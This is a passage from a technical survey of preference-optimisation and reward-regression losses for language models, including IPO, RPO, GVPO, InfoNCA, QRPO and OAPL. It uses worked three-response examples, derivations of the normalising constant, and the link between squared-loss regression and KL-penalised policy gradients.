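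Suppose a dataset has one label for each pair of three responses, with C beating B, B beating A and C beating A. IPO cannot give all three pairs a margin of one half, because the margins of B over A and C over B must add up to that of C over A. The best compromise is a margin of 1/3 for B over A, 1/3 for C over B and 2/3 for C over A. With beta at 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.382, 0.320 and 0.298, and with beta at 0.1 it gives 0.003, 0.051 and 0.946. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained both IPO and DPO on a dataset of this form with a uniform reference. At every beta, DPO ended at a policy that gives only the winning response, while IPO stayed near the reference when the penalty was strong.

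However, IPO's optimum is not the KL-regularised optimum for the original rewards. Suppose preferences follow Bradley–Terry with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for responses A, B and C, and the comparisons are spread evenly over the three pairs. IPO with beta at 1 then gives the responses probabilities of 0.428, 0.315 and 0.257. This is almost exactly the KL-regularised optimum with beta at 5, so using a smaller beta in IPO would largely correct the difference here. It would not do so in general, because win rates level off as reward gaps grow. If C's reward were 10 instead of 2, its IPO margin over A would rise only from 0.408 to 0.577. A response's win rate also depends on the responses it is compared with, so the same response can have a different target in a dataset with stronger alternatives.

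A constant target also does not account for how far apart the two responses' probabilities are under the reference. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can fit IPO perfectly on a pair and still give the preferred response a lower probability than the rejected one. This happens whenever the reference favours the rejected response by more than 1/(2 beta) on the log scale. The reference in the example favours A over C by log(0.5/0.2), about 0.92, so IPO trained on that pair alone makes C the likelier answer only if beta is below about 0.55. Any method with a strong enough penalty does this. IPO is peculiar in setting the same target for a large improvement and a slight one when the labels for both are unanimous.

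IPO is still used, mainly because its target is bounded. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) adopts a version of it on the grounds that DPO's implicit reward can grow until it dominates the KL term. IPO also suits cyclic preferences, because a win rate exists even when no consistent set of scores does. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends IPO to constrained problems and gives guarantees for finite datasets. It also cites a 2024 proof that IPO trained on fresh comparisons finds a Nash equilibrium of a game the policy plays against itself.

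### One loss with a choice of distance and target

Sun and colleagues bring these methods into a single framework, Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO). NVIDIA first used a version of it in 2024 to train Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct. The general loss is

D( m, eta (r(x,y1) − r(x,y2)) ),

where D is a measure of distance and eta rescales the explicit reward. Sun and colleagues consider two distances between a margin a and a target b. One is the squared distance, (a − b)²/2. The other, the backward KL, converts both numbers into Bradley–Terry probabilities and takes the KL divergence between them:

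sigma(b) log( sigma(b)/sigma(a) ) + (1 − sigma(b)) log( (1 − sigma(b))/(1 − sigma(a)) ).

Each choice of distance and target gives a particular method. The last column shows each method applied to C against A, with C preferred, eta at 1 and a label confidence c of 0.9.

| Method | Distance | Target for the margin | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Backward KL | Infinity | Infinity |
| cDPO (DPO with soft labels) | Backward KL | log(c/(1 − c)) | 2.20 |
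| IPO | Squared | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Distilled DPO | Squared | Reward difference | 2 |
| RPO as NVIDIA first used it | Backward KL | Scaled reward difference | 2 |

DPO's place in the table follows from the formula. As b goes to infinity, sigma(b) goes to 1, the second term vanishes, and the first becomes −log sigma(a), which is the DPO loss. For a finite b, the derivative with respect to a is sigma(a) − sigma(b), which is zero only at a = b, so a logistic loss with a finite target is also a matching loss. With a target of 2 for C over A, the backward KL is 0.328 at a margin of 0, 0.067 at 1, 0 at 2 and 0.041 at 3, so it penalises overshooting, as the squared loss does.

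The table shows that reward maximisation and reward regression differ in their target rather than in the shape of their loss. People often think of DPO as classification and REBEL as regression because DPO uses a logistic loss and REBEL a squared loss, but cDPO and NVIDIA's first version of RPO have DPO's loss shape and a finite optimum.

The choice of distance still matters when the policy cannot meet every target, because it determines which errors to tolerate. Suppose the target is 10 and the margin has reached 6. The squared distance, with the usual factor of 1/2, still has a gradient of magnitude 4, but the backward KL has a gradient of magnitude only 0.002, because margins of 6 and 10 both correspond to near-certain preferences. A squared loss therefore concentrates on pairs with large reward differences, while the backward KL mostly ignores the exact size of a large difference. The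 choice matters, for example, when a reward model gives a few responses extreme scores.

The effect of the scale eta depends on the distance. Under the squared distance, doubling eta is the same as halving beta, apart from a constant factor in the loss. Under the backward KL, the optimum still depends only on the ratio of beta to eta, but eta also determines how far the probabilities saturate. Sun and colleagues searched values of eta from 1 to 100. At 100, a reward difference of 0.1 becomes a target of 10, and the loss is almost indistinguishable from DPO's until the margin gets close to 10. If training ends before then, the finite target has no practical effect, even though the two losses have different optima.

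Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the framework cannot represent PPO. All of the framework's losses treat a response as a single unit, whereas PPO assigns credit to individual tokens.

### From pairs to groups

Many datasets and most reinforcement-learning runs have more than two scored responses per prompt. To use this data with DPO, developers often keep the best response and one other, and discard the remaining responses and all the scores. Group Variance Policy Optimization (GVPO) uses the whole group of responses. Zhang, Hong and colleagues introduced it in *GVPO* (2025) and later developed it in a journal version.

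The method starts from the observation that many training losses have gradients of the same form, a weighted sum of grad log pi(y_i|x) over the responses in a group. If the weights sum to zero, adding beta log Z(x) to every implicit reward in the weighted sum changes nothing, because the additions cancel. A pair is the simplest case, with weights of 1 and −1. For k responses, let s_i be the implicit reward of response i and r_i its explicit reward. GVPO sets the weights to

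w_i = ( r_i − mean r ) − ( s_i − mean s ),

where both means are over the group. Each bracket sums to zero, so the weights do as well. The loss that produces this gradient is half the sum of the squared weights,

L_GVPO = (1/2) ( w_1² + ... + w_k² ).

This loss is a squared error between centred implicit rewards and centred explicit rewards. It equals k/2 times the variance of s − r within the group, which gives the method its name. The loss is zero when implicit and explicit rewards differ by the same constant for every response.

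This example again uses the group A, A, B, C, with beta at 1. The policy in the last column is the KL-regularised optimum for a beta of 0.5, so it has moved too far.

| Response | Reward | Weight at the reference | Weight at the optimum | Weight after overshooting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| C | 2 | 1.25 | 0 | −1.25 |
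| Loss | | 1.375 | 0 | 1.375 |

GVPO is REBEL applied to every pair in the group, because the sum of squared deviations from a mean equals the sum of squared differences over all pairs divided by the number of items. At the reference, the six pairs in the table have REBEL losses of 0, 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4. Their sum is 11, and dividing by 4 gives 2.75, which is twice the GVPO loss. With two responses, the losses of the two methods differ only by a constant factor. The group form is convenient because k responses yield k(k − 1)/2 comparisons from only k log-ratios.

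Unlike GRPO, GVPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, and Zhang and colleagues present this as a consequence of the derivation. In a regression, dividing by a prompt's standard deviation s would change the targets to r/s. The optimum would then be the one for a penalty of beta times s, so each prompt would have its own effective penalty.

### What the uniqueness theorem guarantees

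Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL-regularised optimum is the only policy that minimises the expected GVPO loss. The loss cannot be negative and is zero at the optimum, so any other minimiser must also have zero loss. Its implicit rewards would then differ from the explicit rewards by a constant, which makes its probabilities a fixed multiple of the optimum's. Because both sets of probabilities sum to one, that multiple is one and the policies are identical.

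This argument holds for any sampling distribution that can produce every response the reference policy can, however often it produces each one. A policy gradient, by contrast, is an average over the current policy. If the samples come from an older policy, the method has to multiply each one by a probability ratio, which can become very large, or accept a biased gradient. In GVPO, the same policy brings the errors to zero whatever the sampling distribution, which affects only how much each error counts. Developers can therefore mix in old responses, or responses from another source, without knowing how likely that source was to produce them.

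If the sampler never produces B, the last step of the proof fails, because nothing then determines B's probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a similar counterexample for IPO. Zhang and colleagues call the condition mild because a language model gives every response some probability. This is true of the model itself, but common sampling settings cut off unlikely tokens, so some responses can never be sampled. Even when every response can be sampled, the theorem concerns an average over all of them, and a run that draws five or eight per prompt samples almost none. The theorem also assumes that the model can represent the optimum. If it cannot, the best compromise depends on how often the sampler produces each response.

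The squared error also contains a reward-maximisation objective. With beta at 1, expanding the GVPO loss for one prompt gives, apart from a constant and a common factor,

Var( log pi ) − 2 Cov( log pi, log pi_ref ) − 2 Cov( r, log pi ),

where the variance and covariances are over the responses in the group. The last term favours raising the log-probability of high-reward responses, and by itself it has no limit. The variance grows with the square of the log-probabilities, so it eventually outweighs the other two terms and stops the movement. The middle term keeps the policy close to the reference, since without it the variance would pull all the responses in a group towards equal probability.

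Zhang and colleagues tested this by removing terms while training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. When they removed either the variance or the covariance with the reference, the model eventually produced incoherent text. When they removed both, training went well at first but diverged after about a tenth of the run. The results fit the algebra, but they are weaker evidence about reward maximisation in general, because policy-gradient methods usually train with clipping and a learning rate chosen for those methods.

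*GVPO++* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, applies the same loss to distillation, where a small model learns from a larger teacher. The explicit reward is the log-ratio of the teacher to the reference policy. Substituting this into the loss cancels the reference and leaves the variance of log(pi/pi_teacher), which is zero when the student matches the teacher. Since the loss compares the probabilities of whole responses, the student and teacher can use different tokenizers.

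### The softmax version

The backward KL also extends to groups. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives this extension, InfoNCA, from the problem of identifying which one of K responses came from the KL-regularised optimum when the others came from the reference policy. The probability that it was response i is proportional to pi_opt/pi_ref for that response, and so to exp(reward / penalty strength). Z(x) cancels because it is the same for all K responses.

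InfoNCA turns the explicit rewards into soft labels and trains the implicit rewards to reproduce them:

L_InfoNCA = − sum over i of softmax(r/alpha)_i log softmax(s)_i.

Here softmax exponentiates each number and divides by the total, and alpha is a temperature that plays the role of 1/eta in RPO. For A, B and C with alpha at 1, the soft labels are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. At the reference policy, the implicit rewards are all zero and the predictions are 1/3 each, so training raises C's implicit reward and lowers the other two. The gradient reaches zero when the implicit rewards equal r/alpha plus a constant.

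Lowering alpha moves InfoNCA gradually from regression towards classification. At an alpha of 0.1, the label for C is 0.99995 and its target margin over A is 20. As alpha approaches zero, the best response's label approaches 1 and its target margins over the other responses grow to infinity. With two responses, the loss in this limit is exactly DPO's, which is why Chen and colleagues describe DPO as a special case of InfoNCA.

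Like the DPO loss, the InfoNCA and GVPO losses do not change when the log-probabilities of all responses in a group shift by the same amount. Chen and colleagues observed that the probability of the best response could fall during InfoNCA training, as it does under DPO, and designed a companion loss, NCA, that scores each response separately.

### Moving the reference

REBEL was designed to run in rounds. In each round, it samples one response per prompt from the current policy and a second from either the same policy or a fixed dataset. It then minimises the squared loss with the current policy as the reference, and the trained policy becomes the reference for the next round. GVPO also replaces its reference with the latest policy. Fresh samples give these methods some protection against drift, because a bad response that has become common will soon be sampled and given a low score.

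If each round finds the exact solution, the new policy is proportional to the old one times exp(r/beta). This is mirror descent, a classical optimisation method, so expected reward never falls from one round to the next, and after T rounds the shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to 1/T. The KL divergence between successive policies is also bounded if the rewards are. For the three-response example with beta at 1, the rounds go as follows.

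| Rounds | A | B | C | Expected reward | Margin of C over A from the original policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 1.919 | 6 |

After two rounds, the policy is the KL-regularised optimum for the original reference policy and a beta of 0.5. Zhang and colleagues prove the general rule for GVPO by adding up the equations for successive rounds. Each round adds r/beta to the log-ratio, so after n rounds the policy is proportional to the original reference policy times exp(n r/beta), which is the optimum for an effective penalty of beta/n.

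The target in each round is finite, but the total margin grows without limit over successive rounds. With enough rounds, regression converges to the policy that always answers C, as does reward maximisation without a penalty. The number of rounds limits the margin much as the number of passes over the data does for DPO. Unlike in DPO, the margin grows in proportion to the reward differences, so responses with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities however long training continues.

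By this algebra, several rounds with a large beta are equivalent to one round with a small beta. Sun and colleagues argue that the two differ in practice, because developers can check each new reference before continuing, which reduces the risk of reward hacking. A policy close to its reference is also easier to fit from samples. In the example, the reference policy produces C 20% of the time. After one round, the policy produces C 53% of the time, so later rounds have more examples of it to learn from.

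REBEL is also closely related to the natural policy gradient, a method from 2001 that limits how far each step changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. That method needs the inverse of a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Gao and colleagues show that the natural policy gradient amounts to replacing the log-ratios in REBEL's loss with linear approximations and solving the resulting least-squares problem once. REBEL keeps the exact log-ratios and uses ordinary gradient descent, so it doesn't need the matrix. Gao and colleagues also prove that the final policy can perform comparably to any policy that the collected data cover, as long as each round solves its regression well.

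Real runs do not solve each round exactly. Zhang and colleagues set beta to 0.1 in their main experiments on mathematics. With rewards of 0 and 1, solving one round exactly would multiply the odds of a correct answer by exp(10), about 22,000, and raise a success rate of 1% to 99.6%. Each round used 1,024 prompts in batches of 256, which allows only a few gradient updates, so it almost certainly stopped far short of its optimum. In such a run, the learning rate and the number of updates limit how far the policy moves at least as much as beta does.

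## Regressing the reward of a single response

Losses on pairs and groups avoid the normalising constant by comparing responses to the same prompt. Much feedback, however, consists of one score for one response, such as a rating or a thumbs-up, with nothing to compare it to. A pointwise loss fits the implicit reward of that response directly:

L = ( s − (r − c) )²,

where s is the implicit reward, r is the explicit reward and c is a constant for the prompt. The right value of c is beta log Z(x), which is 1.027 in the three-response example with beta at 1.

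With the right constant, a pointwise loss determines more than a pairwise one. If the data contain only C and A, a pairwise loss fixes the ratio of their probabilities but does not constrain B's. The pointwise targets fix C at 0.529 and A at 0.179, which leaves 0.292 for B, its optimal value. If there were many unseen responses, the data would fix only their total probability, but that would still rule out the common shift that DPO allows. The targets may be impossible to meet if the constant is wrong. For example, if c is zero, C would need a probability of 0.2 × exp(2), or 1.478.

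### Fixing or learning the constant

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *UNA*, set c to zero. Their argument applies the log-sum inequality to the penalised objective. For non-negative numbers a_i and b_i with totals a and b, the sum of a_i log(a_i/b_i) is at least a log(a/b), with equality only if all the ratios a_i/b_i are the same. Taking pi(y|x) for a_i and pi_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) for b_i shows that the objective reaches its maximum only when

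pi(y|x) = pi_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/beta) / lambda

for some constant lambda. Wang and colleagues then take the special case lambda = 1, in which the explicit reward equals the implicit reward, and train the policy to close the gap between the two.

The inequality is a valid way to derive the optimum, but lambda must equal Z(x) because probabilities sum to one. The general derivation in the paper's appendix reaches the same conclusion and recovers the formula behind DPO, including the constant. Z(x) is one when the reward is itself the implicit reward of a policy, but there is no reason to expect this when the reward is a score from a person or a reward model. If scores lie between 0 and 1, Z(x) is above one unless every response scores zero. On preference pairs, UNA uses the DPO loss, where the constant cancels, so whether Z(x) is one matters only for single scores.

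Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the constant c with a value function V(x) and trains it together with the policy. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) object in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that joint training gives up the simplicity and stability that make methods like DPO attractive.

The joint loss has the right optimum. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r − s over the responses to the prompt, and substituting this average leaves the variance of r − s, which is GVPO's loss with an unlimited group. However, DRO's data may contain only one response per prompt. A value function that memorised the reward of each response would then bring the loss to zero without changing the policy. DRO therefore depends on the value function learning what prompts have in common.

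*FlowRL* also learns the constant. Its loss comes from generative flow networks, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a reward. A small three-layer network takes the language model's internal representation of the prompt, averaged over its tokens, and estimates log Z(x).

In *GFlowRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this network learns anything useful by replacing its output at each step with a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.2% with the random numbers and 35.6% with the learned network. The size of the gradient exceeded one million at 55 of 421 steps in a FlowRL run, but stayed below 10 in their GRPO run. Liu and colleagues explain that the policy starts from a pretrained model and needs only modest changes, whereas the network starts from random parameters and must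 learn a complicated quantity in the same few hundred updates.

When responses come from the current policy, the constant acts as a baseline, so a wrong value adds variance without changing the average gradient. FlowRL trains on fairly fresh samples, which probably explains much of why a random constant does no harm. The experiment does not show that the constant is unimportant when the data are old.

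Liu and colleagues' method, GFlowRL, replaces the network with an average over the group of sampled responses. With beta at 1, it averages each response's explicit reward minus its implicit reward, and the gradient does not flow through the average. At the optimum, this difference equals log Z(x) for every response, so the average does too. Away from the optimum, the average is not an estimate of log Z(x). At the start of training in the example, it would be about 0.7, the mean reward, instead of 1.027. The discrepancy does not matter, because subtracting the average centres both kinds of reward. Without length normalisation, the error for each response at the start of an update is GVPO's weight with the opposite sign. GFlowRL therefore removes the constant by returning to comparisons within a group. It also clips large errors and weights each response by a capped probability ratio.

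### Changing the reward so that the constant is known

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) keeps the pointwise loss and changes the reward. Matrenok and colleagues start from the fact that Z(x) is the average of exp(r/beta) over responses from the reference policy. It therefore depends on those responses only through the distribution of their rewards. This distribution varies from prompt to prompt, but replacing each reward by its rank makes it the same everywhere. The quantile reward is

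q(x,y) = P( r(x,y') ≤ r(x,y) ), with y' sampled from pi_ref,

the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher than y. If ties have probability zero, the quantile rewards of reference responses are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, since 30% of responses rank in the lowest 30%, and likewise for every other percentage. The average becomes an integral:

Z = ∫ exp(t/beta) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1, = beta ( exp(1/beta) − 1 ).

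This is the same number for every prompt, so the loss needs only one response and its rank. Developers estimate the rank before training by sampling some responses from the reference policy, scoring them and counting how many score no higher than the given response. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 samples per prompt. They calculate that estimating Z(x) directly for the original rewards would take more than 10^40 samples if the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and beta were 0.1.

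The constant beta log Z acts as a threshold, and training initially raises a response's probability only if its quantile reward is above it. With beta at 0.1, the threshold is 0.77, so a response must rank in the top 23% of the reference policy's responses. With beta at 0.01, the threshold is 0.95. Matrenok and colleagues tracked probabilities on a preference dataset in which the preferred responses had an average quantile reward of 0.91 and the rejected ones 0.45. With beta at 0.1, the preferred responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With beta at 0.01 or below, both became less likely, because 0.91 is below the threshold.

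The probabilities of both responses can also fall under DPO, but the DPO loss does not specify by how much, whereas QRPO's target does. But QRPO's loss on the sampled responses does not control which other responses gain the lost probability. With small values of beta, Matrenok and colleagues saw the model improve quickly and later deteriorate sharply, which they attribute to this uncontrolled movement of probability. Some of their best chat results still came from such settings.

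QRPO's optimum is the KL-regularised optimum for the quantile reward, not for the original one. It depends only on how responses rank, not on how much better one is than another. The largest increase in probability, for the top-ranked response, is a factor of exp(1/beta)/Z, which is about 1/beta, or 10 when beta is 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues describe this optimum as close to best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses from the reference model and keeps the best, with N = 1/beta + 1. Using log q as the reward gives best-of-N exactly, with Z = beta/(1 + beta), but it did slightly worse in their preliminary tests.

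The derivation fails when rewards tie, and an automatic checker that scores answers 0 or 1 produces almost only ties. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time. Correct answers have a quantile reward of 1, and wrong answers have 0.9 because each ties with all the other wrong answers. With beta at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.77, both targets are positive, so training would try to make both correct and wrong answers more likely. The targets would require a total probability of 4.3 instead of 1.

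For rewards with fewer than about ten possible values, Matrenok and colleagues instead estimate the frequency of each value and compute Z(x) from it. In the example, this puts the threshold at 0.916, and the optimum is consistent again. But the gap between correct and wrong answers is still only 0.1, equal to the initial success rate. The optimum raises the success rate from 10% to 23%, whereas the original rewards with the same beta would raise it to 99.96%. So on right-or-wrong tasks, the quantile reward weakens the signal most on the hardest problems.

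### Estimating the constant from a group

A*-PO, which Brantley and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the original reward and estimates the constant from samples. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, build on it in a method called OAPL. Both methods take G responses from the reference policy and compute

c = beta log( ( exp(r_1/beta) + ... + exp(r_G/beta) ) / G ).

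This estimate replaces the true average in the definition of beta log Z(x) with a sample average, and it approaches the true value as G grows. For the group A, A, B, C in the example, it gives 1.108 instead of 1.027. It approaches the highest reward in the group as beta becomes very small, and the mean reward as beta becomes very large.

A*-PO keeps the same reference policy throughout training and trains on responses from the current policy. OAPL's reference policy is the copy of the model that generates the responses. Large training systems usually generate responses with one piece of software and train the model with another. The generating copy falls behind the one in training, and the two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text even when the parameters are identical. With the right constant, OAPL needs no probability ratios to correct for this mismatch,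 for the same reason that GVPO needs none.

After a set number of updates, OAPL copies the trained model to the generator, uses that copy as the new reference, and discards the old responses. Ritter and colleagues did this every 50 updates in their main mathematics runs and after about 400 in their coding runs.

Ritter and colleagues also departed from their own derivation by using two values of beta, 1 in the formula for c and 0.001 in the regression. Suppose one of eight responses is correct and receives a reward of 1, while the others receive 0. If beta were 0.001 in both places, c would be 0.998 and the target log-ratio for the correct response would be 2.08. This is log 8, the largest increase possible if correct answers start with an eighth of the probability, since their total probability can grow at most eightfold. With the two values they chose, c is 0.195 and the target log-ratio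 is 805. No policy can raise all correct answers by that much, so the regression can no longer reach zero error.

### The policy that a wrong constant produces

Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, derive the policy that such a regression favours. Let rho be the ratio pi(y|x)/pi_ref(y|x) and let a be the target r − c. If responses come from the reference policy, the expected loss is the average of (beta log rho − a)² under pi_ref. The probabilities in pi must sum to one, so the average of rho under pi_ref must also be one. Adding this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier lambda and setting the derivative with respect to each rho to zero gives

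2 beta ( beta log rho − a ) / rho + lambda = 0.

Writing tau for lambda/(2 beta²) and rearranging,

log rho + tau rho = a/beta.

All responses to a prompt share the same tau, which is chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. The solution is rho = W( tau exp(a/beta) )/tau, where the Lambert function W returns the number w for which w exp(w) equals its input. When tau is zero, rho is exp(a/beta) and the policy is the KL-regularised optimum. Otherwise each implicit reward differs from its target by beta tau rho, so the error is largest for the responses whose probability grows most.

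Tau is positive if the total probability that the targets would require is above one, and negative if it is below one. This total is the average of exp(a/beta) under pi_ref. The table below shows the minimiser for several constants in the three-response example, with beta = 1.

| Constant c | Total probability required | tau | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (mean reward minus beta) | 3.770 | 1.070 | 0.332 | 0.334 | 0.334 |
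| 0 (as in UNA) | 2.793 | 0.794 | 0.307 | 0.336 | 0.357 |
| 0.7 (mean reward) | 1.387 | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.322 | 0.453 |
| 1.027 (beta log Z) | 1 | 0 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 1.5 (too high) | 0.623 | −0.212 | 0.117 | 0.211 | 0.672 |

A constant that is too low makes the policy conservative. With c at zero, the margin of C over A is 1.07 instead of 2, and the reduction is largest for high rewards. For very large targets, rho grows roughly in proportion to a/beta instead of exponentially. Sakhi and colleagues call this implicit pessimism and consider it useful, because a policy that trains on a few old samples should not commit too strongly to the ones that happened to score well. UNA sets its constant to zero, which is too low when scores lie between 0 and 1, unless every response scores zero. Its policy is therefore more conservative than the one its optimality argument describes.

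A constant that is too high has the opposite effect. The targets leave some probability unused, and the response with the highest reward takes most of it. The policy also becomes more sensitive to errors. By the equation above, if tau stays fixed, a small change in a/beta changes log rho by that change divided by 1 + tau rho. An error of 0.1 in C's target would change its log-ratio by about 0.04 when c is zero, by 0.1 when c is exact, and by about 0.35 when c is 1.5. Sakhi and colleagues call the regime with too high a constant unstable, because 1 + tau rho can approach zero. The exact constant lies on the border between the two regimes, so a small error in estimating it can put the solution in either one.

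Adding 1 to the reward of every response therefore changes the solution of a pointwise loss with a fixed constant, but it doesn't change the KL-regularised optimum or any pairwise or groupwise regression of the previous section. The pointwise solution also depends on the distribution the responses come from, unless tau is zero. If they come from another distribution mu, the same derivation gives log rho + tau (pi_ref/mu) rho = a/beta, so the largest errors shift to responses that mu rarely produces.

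The derivation assumes that every response can have its own probability and that the average covers all responses, but a real training run samples very few of them. The sampled responses can then meet targets that the whole set could not, because the probabilities of unsampled responses can change to keep the total at one. The regimes describe what the loss favours in the long run, and an actual model may stop well before that.

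### OAPL's baseline and the Qwen3-8B test

OAPL's formula for c is exact only within each group, where it makes the average of exp((r − c)/beta) equal to one. The same response can appear in many groups with different baselines, and a squared loss fits it to the average of its targets. Because the exponential function is convex, the exponential of this average is smaller than the average of the exponentials. The averaged targets therefore give a total probability below one, which makes tau negative. With groups of two in the example, the averaged targets for A, B and C are −0.473, 0.066 and 0.397, and the total probability is 0.93.

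Sakhi and colleagues describe such a policy as more aggressive than the exponential update, but they compare it with the exponential of these averaged targets, not with the optimum that OAPL was meant to find. The minimiser for groups of two is (0.325, 0.345, 0.330), much closer to the reference than the optimum, (0.179, 0.292, 0.529). Each response's own reward raises its baseline, which narrows the gaps between the targets. In small groups, this bias can therefore leave the policy too close to the reference overall, even though tau is negative. The bias disappears in large groups.

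The analysis helps explain the two values of beta. A large beta in the formula for c moves the baseline towards the group mean, and a mean baseline makes tau positive. Sakhi and colleagues propose setting c to the group mean minus beta, which guarantees that tau is at least 1 without needing a second beta. With this baseline, when all responses in a group have the same reward, each has a target of beta, so training raises their probabilities slightly even if they are all wrong.

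They tested the proposal by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with four responses per prompt. In one set of runs, the model that generated the responses was 32 updates old, and beta was 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001. OAPL became unstable at small values of beta, with less varied outputs and lower accuracy, while the new baseline was stable at all three values. In another set, the generating model was 32, 128 or 256 updates old. The new baseline again trained more steadily and reached higher accuracy, whereas OAPL's outputs either lost their variety or became erratically random.

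However, their version of OAPL used a single beta, whereas Ritter and colleagues used two. The difference is large when beta is small. Suppose one of the four responses is correct and beta is 0.001 in the regression. The table shows each target before division by beta. At the start of training, these numbers are also the relative weights on the gradients of the correct and incorrect responses.

| Baseline | Correct response | Each wrong response |
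|---|---|---|
| OAPL with a single beta | 0.001 | −0.999 |
| OAPL with a beta of 1 in the baseline | 0.643 | −0.357 |
| Group mean minus beta | 0.751 | −0.249 |

With a single beta, training does little more than lower the probability of wrong answers, and nothing in the loss controls where that probability goes. Both alternatives strongly raise the probability of the correct answer, and their weights are similar. The experiment is therefore good evidence against OAPL with a single small beta, but weak evidence against the version that Ritter and colleagues trained, which remained stable in their runs with long delays.

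The results may also have little to do with the sign of tau. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the model solves a problem a quarter of the time. With beta at 0.001, the minimisers for all three baselines put practically all the probability on correct answers, and wrong answers have target log-ratios in the negative hundreds. Since the minimisers hardly differ, the contrast between the runs at this beta probably comes from the path training takes.

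### Matching a distribution and maximising reward

*FlowRL* presents its method as an alternative to maximising reward, but its target, proportional to pi_ref(y|x) exp(k r(x,y)) with k at 15, is the KL-regularised optimum for a beta of 1/15. The paper's own appendix shows that minimising the divergence from this target is the same as maximising

k E_pi[ r(x,y) ] + E_pi[ log pi_ref(y|x) ] + H(pi),

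where H(pi) is the entropy, the average of −log pi(y|x) under pi. The last two terms add up to −KL(pi || pi_ref), so dividing by k gives the penalised objective J with beta = 1/k. The GRPO objective that *FlowRL* sets out for comparison has a KL penalty as well, which keeps its optimum from collapsing onto a single response.

Without the KL penalty, maximising reward does differ from matching FlowRL's target, because a policy that always gives the same correct answer is then as good as any other. FlowRL's target keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference policy, which is a good reason to expect more varied solutions. But any method that finds the KL-regularised optimum also keeps these proportions, whether it uses a squared loss or a policy gradient.

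FlowRL's practical loss also has a different optimum from the target in its derivation. The loss divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, and it divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens so that long responses don't produce huge gradients. If one of eight responses is correct, its normalised reward is about 3 higher than the others, and multiplying by 15 gives a target margin of 45 in log-ratio. If all the responses are n tokens long, the division by length means that zero error requires a margin of 45n, or 45,000 for responses of 1,000 tokens.

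Liu and colleagues use the same length normalisation in GFlowRL and call it a mild approximation whose effect vanishes when responses have similar lengths. If every response has length n, the optimum keeps its exponential form, but the normalisation makes the effective penalty n times weaker. The optimum then gives wrong answers practically no probability, as reward maximisation would.

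## When the two gradients coincide and when training parts ways

With the right constant, reward regression has the same optimum as maximising expected reward with a KL penalty. Few training runs reach that optimum, so the steps towards it also matter. The two methods take the same steps, apart from a constant factor, when every response comes from the current policy, but their steps differ when the responses come from anywhere else.

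### The identity

Let s be the implicit reward of a response and r its explicit reward. For one prompt, take half the variance of their difference over responses from some sampling distribution mu:

L = (1/2) Var_mu( s − r ).

Apart from a constant factor, this is GVPO's loss with an unlimited group. Suppose mu stays fixed while the policy's parameters change, as in ordinary training code, which samples the text first and then differentiates a loss on it. The explicit reward does not depend on the parameters, and the gradient of s is beta grad log pi(y|x), so

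grad L = beta E_mu[ ( s − r − E_mu[ s − r ] ) grad log pi(y|x) ].

Now let mu be the current policy. The average of grad log pi(y|x) under pi is zero, so subtracting the mean makes no difference, and

grad L = −beta E_pi[ ( r − s ) grad log pi(y|x) ] = −beta grad J(pi),

where J is the penalised objective. A step down the squared loss is therefore a step up the penalised objective, beta times as long. In plain gradient descent, a different learning rate makes up for the factor beta. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent size, largely cancel it.

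The three-response example confirms this for a tabular softmax policy, in which each response has its own parameter and a probability proportional to the exponential of that parameter. The gradient of J for each parameter is the response's probability times its centred weight. At the reference policy, all implicit rewards are zero and the mean reward is 0.7, so the centred weights for A, B and C are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. Multiplying by the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives −0.35, 0.09 and 0.26. For the squared loss, s − r is 0, −1 and −2, with a mean of −0.7, so the deviations from the mean are 0.7, −0.3 and −1.3. Multiplying these by the same probabilities gives a gradient of 0.35, −0.09 and −0.26, which is the negative of the gradient of J.

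### RLOO, Contrastive Policy Gradient and AGRO

The identity is about averages over all responses, but a version of it also holds exactly for each sampled group. Flet-Berliac and colleagues proposed a loss in 2024, Contrastive Policy Gradient, that makes this easy to see. Write R_i = r_i − s_i for the KL-shaped reward of response i. For k responses the loss is

( 1/(k − 1) ) × the sum of ( R_i − R_j )² over all pairs,

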